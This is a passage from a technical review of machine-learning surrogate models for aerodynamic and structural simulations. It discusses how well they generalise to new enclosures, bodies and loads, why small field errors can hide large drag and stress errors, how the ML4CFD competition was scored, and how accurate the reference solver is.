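### Memorised flows and clues in the mesh

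The surrogates without boundary conditions did more than learn an average. Each training problem had a different body, and therefore different inputs, so a surrogate could memorise which flow went with which body. Transolver reached a relative L2 error of about 11% on its training problems but 59% on the validation problems, and GeoTransolver reached 11% and 62%. Both models had their lowest validation loss within the first 50 of 250 epochs.

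A low training error does not show that a surrogate has all the inputs it needs. Error on a random split is more informative, because a surrogate that lacks a necessary input will do badly even on test problems similar to those it was trained on. If it does well on a random split but badly on withheld conditions, the more likely cause is too little variety in the training data. However, a random split cannot reveal a missing input that never varies in the dataset.

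A missing input can also go unnoticed because the data contain an accidental substitute for it. In AeroZoo's boxes, the mesh has smaller cells in a wedge from the body towards the outlet. The surrogates predict the velocity at the cell centres, so the crowding of these points reveals the direction of the wake. Given no boundary conditions, Transolver had an error of 18% in boxes with the outlet opposite the inlet and 120% in spheres, whose mesh has no such wedge. Assuming uniform flow gives an error of 4% to 5% in both enclosures, so they are otherwise about equally easy to predict.

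An engineer who asked for velocities on an evenly spaced grid would get much worse results in those boxes than they would expect from the test. Surrogates that predict each point independently avoid this problem because how closely the points are spaced cannot affect their predictions.

### Withholding bodies, speeds and enclosures

When surrogates receive complete boundary conditions as inputs, any remaining loss of accuracy on unfamiliar problems should come mainly from a lack of variety in the training data. Sharpe and colleagues measured this loss by training two versions of each surrogate, one on the random split and one with some kind of problem withheld, then testing both on the same problems of that kind. The table shows the ratio of the second version's velocity error to the first's.

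| Withheld from training | Shared test problems | GeoTransolver | ISLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 147 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Machine parts from a computer-aided design (CAD) collection | 30 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Reynolds numbers above 1 million | 190 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| All enclosures except boxes | 133 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Boxes with two inlets | 87 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| Boxes with the outlet beside the inlet | 34 | 5.9 | between 3.8 and 8.4 |

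New bodies barely changed the surrogates' accuracy, but in new enclosures they were little or no better than assuming uniform flow. In enclosures other than boxes, ISLA had an error of 25.7%, compared with 23.8% for uniform flow. In boxes with two inlets, its error was 145% of the inlet speed, compared with 166% for uniform flow.

Much of this contrast probably arises because AeroZoo has thousands of different bodies but only eight kinds of enclosure. A surrogate trained without one kind of enclosure is therefore trained on at most seven others. The distances between the walls vary from case to case, but varying them in a box with one inlet gives no examples of two air streams colliding.

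The small increase at high Reynolds numbers may reflect the choice of split more than the quality of the surrogates. In AeroZoo, most bodies have smooth flow over nearly their whole surface at Reynolds numbers below 50,000 and turbulent flow over nearly all of it above 200,000. The training problems extend to 1 million, so they already include the turbulent flow found in the test problems. A split at 100,000 would be a harder test. The difference between 1.3 and 1.8 is also uncertain, because each surrogate had only two or three training runs and the results varied considerably between runs.

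### Why unseen cars gave worse results

The results for new bodies seem to contradict the tests on cars, in which PhysicsX and CarBench found errors 1.5 to more than 3 times as large on unseen shapes. This may be because AeroZoo's remaining families are varied enough to cover a new one, whereas most of the car surrogates had trained on only one or two body types. But PhysicsX also trained a surrogate on 248 different cars, and its error on unseen cars was still 2.6 times as large.

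The studies also measure different things. AeroZoo averages the velocity error over all the air in the enclosure, much of it far from the body. The car studies measure surface pressure, which depends more on the details of the shape.

Errors caused by the enclosure may also make errors caused by the body harder to detect. Suppose a new body adds an independent error of 3%. If the surrogate already has an error of 8%, the total rises only to √(8² + 3²) ≈ 8.5%, a relative increase of about 7%. If it starts at 4%, the total rises to 5%, a relative increase of 25%.

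A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train one kind of surrogate with and without cars, on equal numbers of cases, and measure both surface pressure and velocity on the same test cars. They would then repeat the experiment with every body in the same type of enclosure. If the loss appeared only in surface pressure, the choice of measure would explain the difference. If it appeared only with a single type of enclosure, errors from the enclosures had masked it. If it appeared in neither case, the variety of AeroZoo's bodies would be the most likely explanation.

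Much of this can be tested without new simulations. AeroZoo includes the pressure on every body and a split that holds its cars out of training, but Sharpe and colleagues report results for only two of the seven families, the blobs and the CAD parts.

### New materials in solid parts

Researchers in solid mechanics had studied such changes several years earlier. In *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) simulated stretching soft square blocks in both directions. Each block contained a stiffer region shaped like a handwritten digit. Their surrogates predicted the change in the block's stored energy from its stiffness at 784 points. In most of the training data, the digit was 90 or 100 times as stiff as the material around it.

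They distinguished three kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the physical behaviour does not. They produced one by lowering the stiffness ratio to 75 and 50, at which the digit still hardly deforms. In a mechanism shift, the behaviour changes too, as it does at ratios of 25 and 10, where the digit stretches with the rest of the block. Sampling bias means the training cases are unrepresentative. To test it, they kept the ratio at 100 and mostly chose training blocks in which higher total stiffness went with more stored energy, then removed or reversed that pattern in the test blocks.

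Yuan and colleagues compared ordinary training with three remedies that were popular at the time. Each remedy divides the training cases into labelled groups, such as the two stiffness ratios, and penalises a model for treating the groups differently. One of them, risk extrapolation, minimises

R₁ + R₂ + λ · Var(R₁, R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the errors on the two groups and λ sets the size of the penalty. A rule that works for only one group then scores badly. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for a convolutional network, together with the standard deviation of the correct answers, which is the error of always predicting their mean.

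| Change | Standard deviation of the answers | Error, ordinary training | Error, best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, ratio 75 | 48.2 | 22.5 | 8.8 |
| Covariate shift, ratio 50 | 44.9 | 35.8 | 7.9 |
| Mechanism shift, ratio 25 | 37.9 | 42.9 | 7.7 |
| Mechanism shift, ratio 10 | 31.4 | 31.2 | 10.6 |
| Sampling bias removed | about 47 | 13.2 | 11.7 |

At a ratio of 25, the ordinary network was less accurate than always predicting the mean. Its inputs included the stiffness at every point, so it lacked only training cases in which the digit deformed. Risk extrapolation was the best remedy for all four stiffness ratios and removed most of the error, but none of the remedies helped much against sampling bias.

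The remedies were less effective in other tests. With a simpler network, the best one lowered the error at a ratio of 50 from 92.5 to 44.2, which is still about as bad as predicting the mean. On a second dataset, with letters in place of digits, a different remedy was usually best, so an engineer could not have known in advance which to use. Setinek and colleagues later had a similar difficulty choosing models for new conditions in SIMSHIFT. Yuan and colleagues did not study entirely new physical regimes, such as soft tissue stretched so far that it stiffens.

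Retraining on new simulations is a more direct remedy for lost accuracy than a training penalty. The surrogates that Jha and colleagues built for magnetic soft structures took the material, load and magnetic field as inputs, but lost substantial accuracy when stiffness and loading moved outside the training range. Retraining them on new finite-element solutions widened the range in which they were useful.

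The new simulations have to cover the conditions that matter. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) estimates the probability that a slope of uneven soil will collapse. With extra training cases from the region where slopes fail, a linear surrogate gave 0.00067. Without them it gave 0.0016, more than twice as high, because its training data had hardly any examples of the weak soils that cause a collapse.

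### New loads on plates and beams

Kunz and Choudhary used steel plates with holes to test new loads and new shapes together. They trained on pulls between 1,000 and 10,000 pounds per square inch (psi), leaving a gap around 5,000, and tested at 800, 5,000 and 12,000 psi. They also tested seven new holes: a hexagon, a triangle, a figure of eight, a J in two sizes and a running-track shape in two orientations. On the training plates, predictions for the new loads were poor in only two cases, as the R² values below show.

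| Plate | 800 psi | 5,000 psi | 12,000 psi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-inch round hole | 0.994 | 0.9999 | 0.999 |
| 1-inch round hole | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| No hole | −0.01 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Kunz and Choudhary explain that their surrogate relies heavily on the points along the edge of a hole, where stress is usually highest. The plain plate has no such points, and the 1-inch hole has very few because it is only about one mesh element wide. Losses were larger on the new holes, especially the larger J.

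They also compared their surrogate with three conventional models. On the hexagon, their surrogate reached an R² of 0.97, while the best conventional model reached only 0.62. They attribute this to the conventional models memorising positions on the plate. A more basic reason is that those models received only the coordinates of each point and the load, with no information about where the hole was. The same point under the same load has a different stress in each plate, so these models could at best predict something like an average over the training plates. The comparison therefore shows the value of including the geometry, but is weak evidence about which kind of model is better.

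*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Informed Learning* (Singh, 2025) tests whether training on several types of load helps a surrogate. Singh simulated steel I-beams fixed at one end and applied a force at the other end that bent them vertically, bent them sideways or twisted them. One kind of surrogate had an error of 3.83% when trained on all three types of load and 4.00% when trained on one. Singh concludes that a surrogate learns more about how stress and strain are related when the loads vary.

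The other results do not support this conclusion. The two other kinds of surrogate that Singh trained both ways on the same range of forces had lower error when trained on a single type of load (9.2% against 9.7%, and 5.9% against 6.9%). The comparison is also uneven, because each surrogate was tested on the types of load it had trained on. The type of load was an input and the data were split at random, so the study shows that one surrogate can handle three known types of load, but not how accurate it would be on a fourth.

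### What scaling and symmetry can repair

Engineers can avoid some failures without new simulations, because the governing equations determine how the answer must change. The simplest case is a change to the problem that doesn't change the physics. Sharpe (2026), in *ISLA*, rotated the car, the road and the wind together and tested Transolver and GeoTransolver surrogates that had been trained only on cars facing one way. The pressure pattern on the car stays the same under this rotation, but the surrogates' error rose from 4% to more than 100%.

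Training on randomly rotated cars reduces this problem, but made the surrogates about 4% less accurate on cars in the usual position. ISLA avoids it by using only distances and relative angles as inputs, and its error changed by at most 1%. The inputs to Kunz and Choudhary's plate surrogate include the horizontal and vertical distances between neighbouring points, which change when the plate turns, although they describe the surrogate as unaffected by rotation.

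Physical units offer a similar opportunity. Flows at low speed around bodies of the same shape have the same pattern if they have the same Reynolds number,

Re = UL / ν

where U is the speed, L the length of the body and ν the viscosity of the fluid divided by its density. A 4-metre car in air at 30 metres per second and a 1-metre model of it in water at 8 metres per second both have a Reynolds number of about 8 million. A surrogate that works with lengths divided by L and speeds divided by U can use either simulation to predict the other flow.

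Inlet speeds in AeroZoo vary by a factor of 200. GeoTransolver had an error of 47.5% when it worked in metres and seconds, even with complete boundary conditions, and 15.2% when lengths and speeds were scaled separately for each problem. The scaled surrogate still needs the Reynolds number as an input, because otherwise two problems with the same shape and different flows would have identical inputs. *GLOBE* (Sharpe, 2025) adds that this kind of scaling works only if the inputs include every length that affects the flow, such as the height of the surface roughness when roughness matters.

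For the steel plates, scaling would have removed the need to test new loads. The stress in a linearly elastic plate is proportional to the pull p, so

stress = p · g(position, shape, Poisson's ratio)

where g is the stress pattern under a unit pull, and Poisson's ratio measures how much the material narrows when stretched. The 20 loads on each plate therefore repeat a single pattern, and the 220 training simulations contain only 11 different ones. A surrogate that predicted g would have the same R² at every load, which would repair the poor results at 800 psi but not those for new holes. The stiffness of the material does not appear in the formula, so the same surrogate would also work for another metal with a similar Poisson's ratio.

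Linear problems also allow superposition, which means adding the responses to separate loads to get the response to the combined load. An engineer could predict how Singh's beams move under combined bending and twisting by adding the predictions for each, without training the model on any combination. This does not work for von Mises stress, which is never negative. A pull and an equal push cancel, but adding their von Mises stresses gives twice the stress of either one. A surrogate intended for combined loads should therefore predict the separate stress components.

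In Shikhman's heated plate, raising all the fixed edge temperatures by the same amount raises the temperature everywhere by that amount. A program could subtract the average edge temperature before the prediction and add it back afterwards, which would correct exactly for any uniform shift in the edge temperatures.

Superposition covers only combinations of loads that the surrogate can already handle. If all the training loads spread smoothly over a part, no combination of them produces a sharply concentrated load. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) warns that such surrogates can fail badly on loads with finer detail than those in training, even if their error on familiar loads is very low.

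### Where proportional behaviour ends

Superposition fails when the response is not proportional to the load. In a flow, the momentum equation contains the velocity multiplied by its own rate of change, so doubling the velocity quadruples that term. As a result, the flow from two inlets is not the sum of the flows from each. The table lists four common causes of this failure and gives a number for each that an engineer can compare with the training cases.

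| Effect | What happens | Number to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Plasticity | The metal yields, stretches much further and does not spring back fully | Stress divided by yield stress |
| Contact | A gap closes and one part starts to support another | Movement divided by the width of the gap |
| Buckling | A compressed part suddenly bows sideways | Load divided by the buckling load |
| Flow separation | The air leaves the surface and forms a wake | Reynolds number and angle to the flow |

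The steel plates would yield within the range of loads tested. An 8-inch hole in a 10-inch plate leaves 2 inches of metal to carry the force, so the average stress beside the hole is five times the applied stress. Ordinary structural steel yields at about 36,000 psi, which this plate would reach at an applied stress of about 7,200 psi. At 12,000 psi, the surrogate reproduces a linear calculation with an R² of 0.999, but a real plate of that steel would already have yielded.

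A surrogate can also lack an input it needs when the material deforms plastically. A plate that has yielded under an earlier, larger load has different stresses under the present load than a new plate does. A surrogate that receives only the present load cannot distinguish the two plates, so it also needs the loading history as an input.

Scaling still helps with nonlinear behaviour, because it lets simulations of one object stand in for those of another. Consider a family of springs with force F = kx + cx³, which includes the earlier example with k = 1 and c = 0.1. With the stretch measured in units of x₀ = √(k/c), every such spring follows the same curve:

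F / (kx₀) = X + X³, where X = x/x₀

For the earlier spring, x₀ is about 3.16, so training data up to x = 1 reach only X = 0.32. The prediction at x = 3 needs X = 0.95. A second spring with c = 1 has x₀ = 1, so stretching it from 0 to 1 covers every X up to 1. Data from this spring would have covered the first spring's prediction at x = 3, where the straight line was 43% too low.

The stiffness ratio in Yuan and colleagues' blocks shows the limit of this approach. The ratio is already a pure number, so changing units cannot turn a ratio of 10 into a ratio of 100, and only simulations at lower ratios can show how the digit deforms there. Before using a surrogate on a new case, an engineer can calculate such numbers in a few minutes and check whether they lie within the training range. This check covers only effects the engineer has thought of, so an engineer who does not expect two parts to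 touch will not measure the gap between them.

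## Whether a small field error means correct forces, stresses and rankings

Engineers usually use a predicted field to find a particular result, such as the drag of a car, the highest stress in a bracket or the best of several designs. Most published tests report an average field error, and a surrogate with a low average error can still get these results wrong.

### How pressure errors add up to a drag error

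Drag is a sum over a body's surface, so pressure errors in different places can cancel or accumulate. The best surrogate in *SHIFT-Truck* (2026), a benchmark of simulated pickup trucks, had an average pressure error of about 2% of the dynamic pressure (half the air density times the speed squared). How much an error of that size changes the drag depends on where the predicted pressure is too high and where it is too low.

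| Pattern of the pressure error | Error in the drag coefficient |
|---|---|
| Too high everywhere | 0 |
| Too high or too low at random in 100 patches of equal frontal area | about 0.004 |
| Too high on surfaces facing forwards, too low on those facing backwards | 0.04 |

In the first case, the extra push on the front of the car balances the extra push on the back. In the last case, both errors increase the drag, by about 14% for a car with a drag coefficient of 0.28. For this reason, *HiLiftAeroML* (2026), a dataset of aircraft simulations, warns that the model with the smallest field error may not predict lift or drag most accurately.

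Friction is harder to predict because it depends on a very thin layer of air, called the boundary layer. Air touching the surface does not move, and air speed rises across the layer to nearly that of the surrounding flow. Friction is proportional to how steeply the speed rises at the surface. If a surrogate's velocity is wrong by half the flow speed in a layer that fills 0.1% of the volume, but exact elsewhere, the relative L2 error over the volume is only about √0.001 × 0.5 = 1.6%. An average over mesh cells gives the layer more weight, because solvers use many small cells there.

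*NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this with MARIO, a surrogate for airfoils. One of MARIO's inputs marks the points close to the surface. Removing that input raised the relative error from 0.115 to 0.151 for lift and from 0.79 to 4.78 for drag. The paper labels these figures as percentages, but its scoring thresholds suggest that they are ratios, so 0.79 probably means 79%. Even with the input, MARIO ranked the airfoils almost perfectly by lift (rank correlation 0.997) but nearly at random by drag (0.10).

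Solvers have a similar difficulty. *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training* (2026) reports that an airfoil's drag converged much more slowly than its lift or the flow field as the mesh became finer. Sharpe and colleagues likewise found that surface forces were more sensitive than velocities to the mesh near the walls.

### Why stresses can be wrong when displacements are right

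Stress depends on how quickly the displacement changes from point to point. Suppose that an engineer fixes one end of a bar of length 1 and pulls the other, so that the true displacement at position x is u = x in suitable units. A surrogate predicts

û = x + 0.01 sin(20πx)

which adds ten small waves along the bar. The relative L2 error in displacement is

(0.01/√2) / (1/√3) ≈ 1.2%

The strain is the slope of the displacement. Its true value is 1 everywhere, and the surrogate's value is 1 + 0.2π cos(20πx). The relative error in strain is therefore

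0.2π/√2 ≈ 44%

In an elastic bar, stress is proportional to strain, so both have the same relative error. The highest predicted stress is 63% too high.

The strain error grows with the number of waves in the displacement error. An error of 0.01 sin(πx), a single bulge along the bar, is the same size in displacement but gives a strain error of only 2.2%.

Suppose a second surrogate predicts û = 1.05x. Its displacement and stress are both 5% too high. Its displacement error is about four times the first surrogate's, but its stress error is about one-ninth as large. An engineer who chose by displacement error would pick the wrong surrogate for a strength check.

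Checking the average stress along the bar would not reveal the problem either, because the first surrogate predicts the bar's total extension correctly and so gets that average exactly right.

### Training and scoring in the energy norm

Cao and Song found the same reversal in trained networks. They simulated flat plates with up to three round holes and solid blocks with up to three spherical cavities, choosing the size and position of each hole and cavity at random. Each part was fixed on one face and carried four separate loads: a pull and a downward force on the opposite face, a force along the top, and a downward force throughout the material, like weight. They trained the networks on 1,024 parts of each kind, tested them on 256 others, and repeated each training run from three random starting points.

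They trained one transformer to minimise the displacement error and an identical one to minimise the error in the energy norm, which measures the elastic energy of the stress error. They trained a third to minimise the potential energy, without using solver results. They also trained a graph network, which passes information between neighbouring mesh points, to minimise the displacement error. The table gives the average errors for the blocks. The last column gives the share of the most highly stressed tenth of mesh elements that the surrogate also placed in its top tenth.

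| Surrogate | Trained on | Displacement error | Von Mises stress error | Peak stress error | Most stressed tenth found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | Displacement | 1.7% | 29.6% | 48.8% | 68% |
| Transformer | Energy norm | 2.3% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 86% |
| Transformer | Potential energy only | 3.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% | 79% |
| Transformer | Displacement | 4.7% | 37.0% | 78.4% | 62% |

The graph network has the smallest displacement error, but its stress error is nearly seven times that of the transformer trained in the energy norm. One extreme failure inflates the averages in the last row. Training the transformer in the energy norm instead of on displacement still reduced its median stress error by a factor of 6.1.

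The cause is clearer for the plates. The two transformers trained on solver results had similar displacement errors there, 5.1% with displacement training and 5.5% with energy-norm training, but the first had a stress error of 23.5% and the second 10.6%. Displacement training penalises smooth and wavy errors of the same size equally, whereas the energy norm penalises wavy errors more because they cause larger strains.

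Cao and Song then committed to eight claims in advance and tested them on 686 new blocks and 4,111 new plates. Seven held, but the claim that energy-norm training clearly lowers the average squared energy-norm error on plates did not. That error fell by 78% on the original test plates but by only 43% on the new ones, which was within the noise they had allowed for. A few very bad predictions caused the smaller reduction, and the median error still fell by about as much as before. An engineer checking strength therefore needs to look at a surrogate's worst predictions as well as its average error.

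A small average stress error doesn't guarantee the right peak stress either. For comparison, Cao and Song approximated each block's displacement with smooth polynomials, a classical method that needs the stiffness matrix but no training. Its displacement error was 0.8% and its von Mises error 4.5%, about the same as the best transformer's, but its peak stress was off by 22%. Smooth polynomials probably can't follow the sharp rise in stress beside a cavity or a fixed edge. Errors in peak stress are also hard to interpret when the peak lies at a fixed edge, because the solver's own value there can keep growing as the mesh becomes finer.

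The study covers only linear elastic parts. Only the transformer was trained in the energy norm, so the study doesn't show whether the graph network's rough stresses come from its training or its structure.

### How a surrogate outscored its own solver

When a competition combines several measures, its organizers have to choose how much weight to give each. In the ML4CFD competition, about 240 teams trained models on 103 simulations to predict the flow around airfoils. Yagoubi and colleagues tested the entries on 200 ordinary cases and on 496 out-of-distribution cases with Reynolds numbers above or below the training range.

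Field accuracy and speed on the ordinary cases made up 40% of the score, and lift and drag on those cases made up another 30%. The remaining 30% covered all of these measures on the out-of-distribution cases. The winning surrogate scored 84.68, higher than the 82.5 scored by the solver that had produced the correct answers.

The published formula and partial scores show where the points came from.

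| Part of the score | Maximum | Solver | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields, ordinary cases | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Lift and drag, ordinary cases | 30 | 30 | 26.25 |
| Fields, lift and drag, out-of-distribution cases | 22.5 | 22.5 | 18.75 |
| Speed | 17.5 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Total | 100 | 82.5 | 84.7 |

The share of the speed points that an entry receives is

log₁₀(speed-up) / log₁₀(10,000)

The solver earns no speed points because its speed-up over itself is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The winner was 163 times as fast, which earned it 55% of the speed points. Compared with the solver, it gained 9.7 points for speed and lost 7.5 for accuracy. With the winner's accuracy, any speed-up above about 52 would have beaten the solver's score.

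The accuracy scoring is also coarse. A surrogate earns zero, one or two points on each measure, with full marks for any error below a threshold. In the competition's preliminary edition, that threshold was 0.1 for velocity and 1 for drag. If the figures are ratios, an average drag error just under 100% counted as "great". The final edition probably kept the thresholds for lift and drag, because applying them gives MARIO's published score of 75% on those measures. In that case, MARIO would have received full marks for its drag error of 0.79 and none for its drag ranking.

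Under these weights, the winner gained more points for speed than it lost for accuracy. No entry could have been more accurate than the solver, because the solver's results were the correct answers. In the published version of the paper, *ML4CFD Competition* (2025), the organisers state that the result does not mean the winner could replace the solver or was better overall, even for this task.

The winning method is still a good choice for so little data. A team from the aerospace company Safran deformed every mesh to a common shape, reduced each field to at most a few dozen numbers, and predicted those numbers with Gaussian processes. Training took less than ten minutes without a graphics processor. Each predicted field is a weighted sum of fields computed by the solver, so the predicted air speed is almost zero at the surface, which the team considered essential for predicting the forces.

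### Scoring every point on the surface

To integrate a force, an engineer needs the pressure over the whole surface. CarBench's main results use 10,000 points per car, while the solver's surface meshes have 370,000 to 550,000. Elrefaie and colleagues therefore scored all eleven models in three ways on the same 61 test cars:

- **Subsampled** scoring uses only the 10,000 predicted points.
- **Interpolated** scoring estimates the pressure at every mesh point from those 10,000 predictions.
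- **Patchwise** scoring divides the mesh into groups of 10,000 points and runs the model on each group, so that it predicts every point itself.

| Model | Subsampled | Interpolated | Patchwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 37.6% | 39.4% | 37.9% |
| RegDGCNN | 19.5% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Transolver | 14.4% | 27.1% | 14.8% |
| TransolverLarge | 13.9% | 27.0% | 14.4% |
| AB-UPT | 13.1% | 26.9% | 13.5% |

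Interpolation about doubled the relative L2 error of the best models and hardly changed PointNet's. It also hid most of the differences between models. RegDGCNN's error was 49% larger than AB-UPT's on the subsampled points but only 4% larger after interpolation. With patchwise scoring, no model's error rose by more than half a percentage point, and the ranking did not change.

This is partly because an added error matters less to a model that is already inaccurate, as with the enclosure errors in AeroZoo. But if the errors are independent, interpolation must also add more error for AB-UPT (about 23%) than for PointNet (12%) to produce these results. Elrefaie and colleagues explain that accurate predictions contain more fine detail, which interpolation loses.

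Patchwise scoring takes 37 to 55 runs per car for most models, but it is still faster than the interpolation used here. Scoring all eleven models on all 1,154 test cars would take an estimated 4.4 hours on a graphics processor with patchwise scoring and about 234 hours with this interpolation.

Even on the full mesh, an average hides the largest errors. Half of AB-UPT's errors at individual points are below 1.4% of the dynamic pressure, but one in a hundred is above 17%. Large errors tend to occur where the surface curves sharply. CarBench does not report drag or lift, so it does not show how much these errors affect the forces.

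### Predicting drag directly or from the fields

A surrogate can also predict drag from the shape alone, without predicting a field. *Car Drag Coefficient Prediction from 3D Point Clouds* (2026) does this by dividing each DrivAerNet++ car into slices from front to back. The model's average error in the drag coefficient was 0.006, about 2% of a typical value, and its R² was 0.953. This approach can use data from old projects for which a company kept only the drag figures, and it avoids integrating field errors over the surface.

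The disadvantages of predicting drag directly are that each simulation provides one number for training instead of hundreds of thousands, and that the engineer can't see which part of the car causes the drag. In *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design*, Yang, Gholami and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work on airfoils in which direct prediction generalised poorly. They built two versions of their wing surrogate, one that predicts the coefficients directly and one that predicts the surface flow and integrates it to get them.

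A model can predict integrated forces accurately even when its predicted fields are only moderately accurate. On 34 unseen DrivAerML saloons, Sharpe's GLOBE surrogate had errors of 8.9% in pressure and 9.7% in friction, but an R² of 0.976 for integrated drag. *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (2025) reports an aircraft test in which the R² for lift and drag rounded to 1.0 and no error exceeded 2%.

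GLOBE's higher R² doesn't show that integration is better than direct prediction, because DrivAerML contains variants of a single saloon and DrivAerNet++ covers three body types. A fair comparison would train both kinds of surrogate on the same cars. An engineer who has both can compare their predictions for each new design, since a large disagreement means at least one is wrong.

### When the right order is enough

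An engineer who only wants the best of several designs can tolerate an error that is the same for all of them. Whether the model ranks the designs correctly depends on how much its error varies between them, compared with their true differences.

The direct drag surrogate's average error of 0.006 gives a rough idea of the scale. If its errors are independent and normally distributed, it reverses the order of two cars this often:

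| True difference in drag coefficient | Chance of reversing the order |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 32% |
| 0.01 | 18% |
| 0.02 | 3% |

The real chances of ranking two similar cars wrongly are probably lower, because a surrogate tends to make similar errors on both. Still, a high rank correlation on a varied test set can come mostly from pairs of cars that are easy to tell apart. A team choosing between close variants should therefore measure the rank correlation among such variants.

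A surrogate can rank designs almost perfectly and still mislead an optimiser that follows slopes. Suppose a design has one parameter x between 0 and 1 and its true cost is x, so the best design is at x = 0. A surrogate predicts a cost of x + 0.02 sin(20πx). Its rank correlation with the true cost is above 0.99, but its curve has ten dips. An optimiser that starts at x = 0.5 and moves downhill stops in the nearest dip. As with the bar, a small wavy error causes a large error in the slope.

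Cenzato and colleagues simulated more race-car wings in the parts of the design space where a small change in shape causes a large change in lift or drag.

A team also needs the actual values, not just the order of the designs, when a design has to meet a fixed limit or when the team has to weigh lower drag against extra weight or cost.

### Choosing measures for each use

The measures below follow from how each use turns a field into a decision.

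| Use | Main measure | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding regions of high pressure or separated flow | Relative L2 error on the full mesh | The error that 1% of points exceed |
| Estimating drag or lift | Average error in the coefficient | Pressure and friction errors on the surface |
| Choosing between designs | Rank correlation among similar designs | The solver's ranking of the surrogate's first choice |
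| Optimising by following slopes | Error in the change between neighbouring designs | A solver run on the final design |
| Checking strength | Von Mises and peak stress errors | The worst cases, and the share of highly stressed regions found |
| Checking stiffness or clearance | Error in the largest displacement | Displacement error where parts might touch |

Field errors are still useful when the goal is an accurate force, because they can reveal that a drag value is correct only because errors in different places cancel. If a surrogate predicts pressure that is too high on both the front and the back of every test car, its drag may be correct for those cars but wrong for a new shape on which the errors no longer cancel.

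Engineers can compute many of these measures with existing software. NVIDIA's *Don’t Yet Trust the Model, Test the Physics* introduces PhysicsNeMo CFD, an open set of tools that runs different surrogates on the same data and reports field errors alongside errors in drag and lift. NVIDIA points out that a surrogate can have a low mean squared error and still violate physical constraints, so the tools also include physical checks. Engineers must choose which measures to run, and they can add their own measures, surrogates and datasets.

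When deciding whether to use a surrogate, setting a separate limit for each important measure is safer than using a weighted total like ML4CFD's, in which speed can offset poor drag predictions. For example, a team could require an average drag error below 0.003 and a rank correlation above 0.9 among close variants, then pick the fastest surrogate that meets both limits.

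## Whether the solver is accurate enough to serve as the reference

Nearly all the error figures so far measure the difference between a surrogate's predictions and a solver's. An engineer needs to know how far the surrogate's predictions are from the real flow or part, which also depends on the solver's own errors.

### Four errors between a prediction and reality

Each of the four errors that Sharpe and colleagues distinguish needs its own kind of test.

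| Error | Example of a cause | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The equations differ from reality | A turbulence model that puts flow separation in the wrong place | Compare the solver with physical experiments |
| The solver differs from the exact solution of its equations | A coarse mesh | Refine the mesh and run the solver again |
| The surrogate differs from the solver on familiar cases | Too few training cases | Test on a random split |
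| The surrogate differs by more on unfamiliar cases | A new body type | Withhold a whole family |

Whether to improve the solver or the surrogate depends on the sizes of their errors. Suppose a solver's drag typically differs from wind-tunnel drag by 5%, and a surrogate's drag from the solver's by 3%. If the two errors are independent, the surrogate's typical error against the wind tunnel is √(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8%. Halving the surrogate's error lowers this only to 5.2%, while halving the solver's lowers it to 3.9%.

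A solver error that is the same for every variant of a car does not affect comparisons between the variants, and the same is true of a surrogate's errors.

### Estimating the solver's error by refining the mesh

Nobody knows the exact solution for the flow around a car, so engineers estimate the second error by solving the same case on finer and finer meshes. They usually assume that a result f depends on the cell width h as

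f(h) ≈ f* + C·hᵖ

where f* is the value on an infinitely fine mesh, C is a constant, and the order p describes how quickly the error shrinks. Three meshes give three equations for the three unknowns. Solving them for f* is called Richardson extrapolation.

Suppose an engineer computes a drag coefficient on three meshes and makes the cells 1.5 times narrower at each step.

| Mesh | Drag coefficient | Change from the previous mesh |
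|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0.2881 | |
| Medium | 0.2836 | −0.0045 |
| Fine | 0.2816 | −0.0020 |

The first change is 2.25 times the second, and 2.25 is 1.5², so p = 2. The extrapolated value is

f* = 0.2816 − 0.0020 / (1.5² − 1) = 0.2800

The medium mesh is therefore off by 0.0036, although refining it changed the result by only 0.0020. The error is 1.8 times the change when p is 2 and three times when p is 1, so treating the change as the error overstates the solver's accuracy.

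The method takes a lot of computing, because making the cells 1.5 times narrower in all three directions requires about 3.4 times as many. It also fails when the results do not approach a limit steadily, for example because the air separates at a different place on the finer mesh.

### How accurate AeroZoo's flows are

Sharpe and colleagues ran such a study on nine cases: seven problems from AeroZoo, a flat plate and a sphere. They solved each case again on the original mesh, a finer mesh, a coarser mesh, and a mesh with a much thinner first layer of cells along the walls. Changes in velocity are percentages of the inlet speed.

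| Change to the solver run | Mean change in velocity | Median change in force |
|---|---|---|
| Cells 1.5 times narrower | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| Thinner first layer at the walls | 1.2% | 6.9% |

Running the original mesh on another computer cluster changed the velocity by 0.007%. ISLA, the most accurate surrogate in the benchmark, has a velocity error of 8.2%, about six times the change from refining the mesh. After allowing for the extrapolation, Sharpe and colleagues estimate that ISLA's error is two to four times the solver's.

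This comparison probably makes the solver look more accurate than it is, because the nine cases are easier than the benchmark as a whole. They include no box with two inlets or with the outlet beside the inlet, where ISLA's errors are largest and the solver's may be larger too. The mesh change averaged 1.5% over the AeroZoo cases that finished. For forces, the errors estimated by extrapolation were 1.5 to 3.4 times as large as the mesh change. If the same holds for velocity, the solver's error is about 2% to 5%. ISLA's error is only 3.0% in open boxes, which supplied four of the seven AeroZoo cases, so in those boxes ISLA may already be as close to the solver as the solver is to the exact solution.

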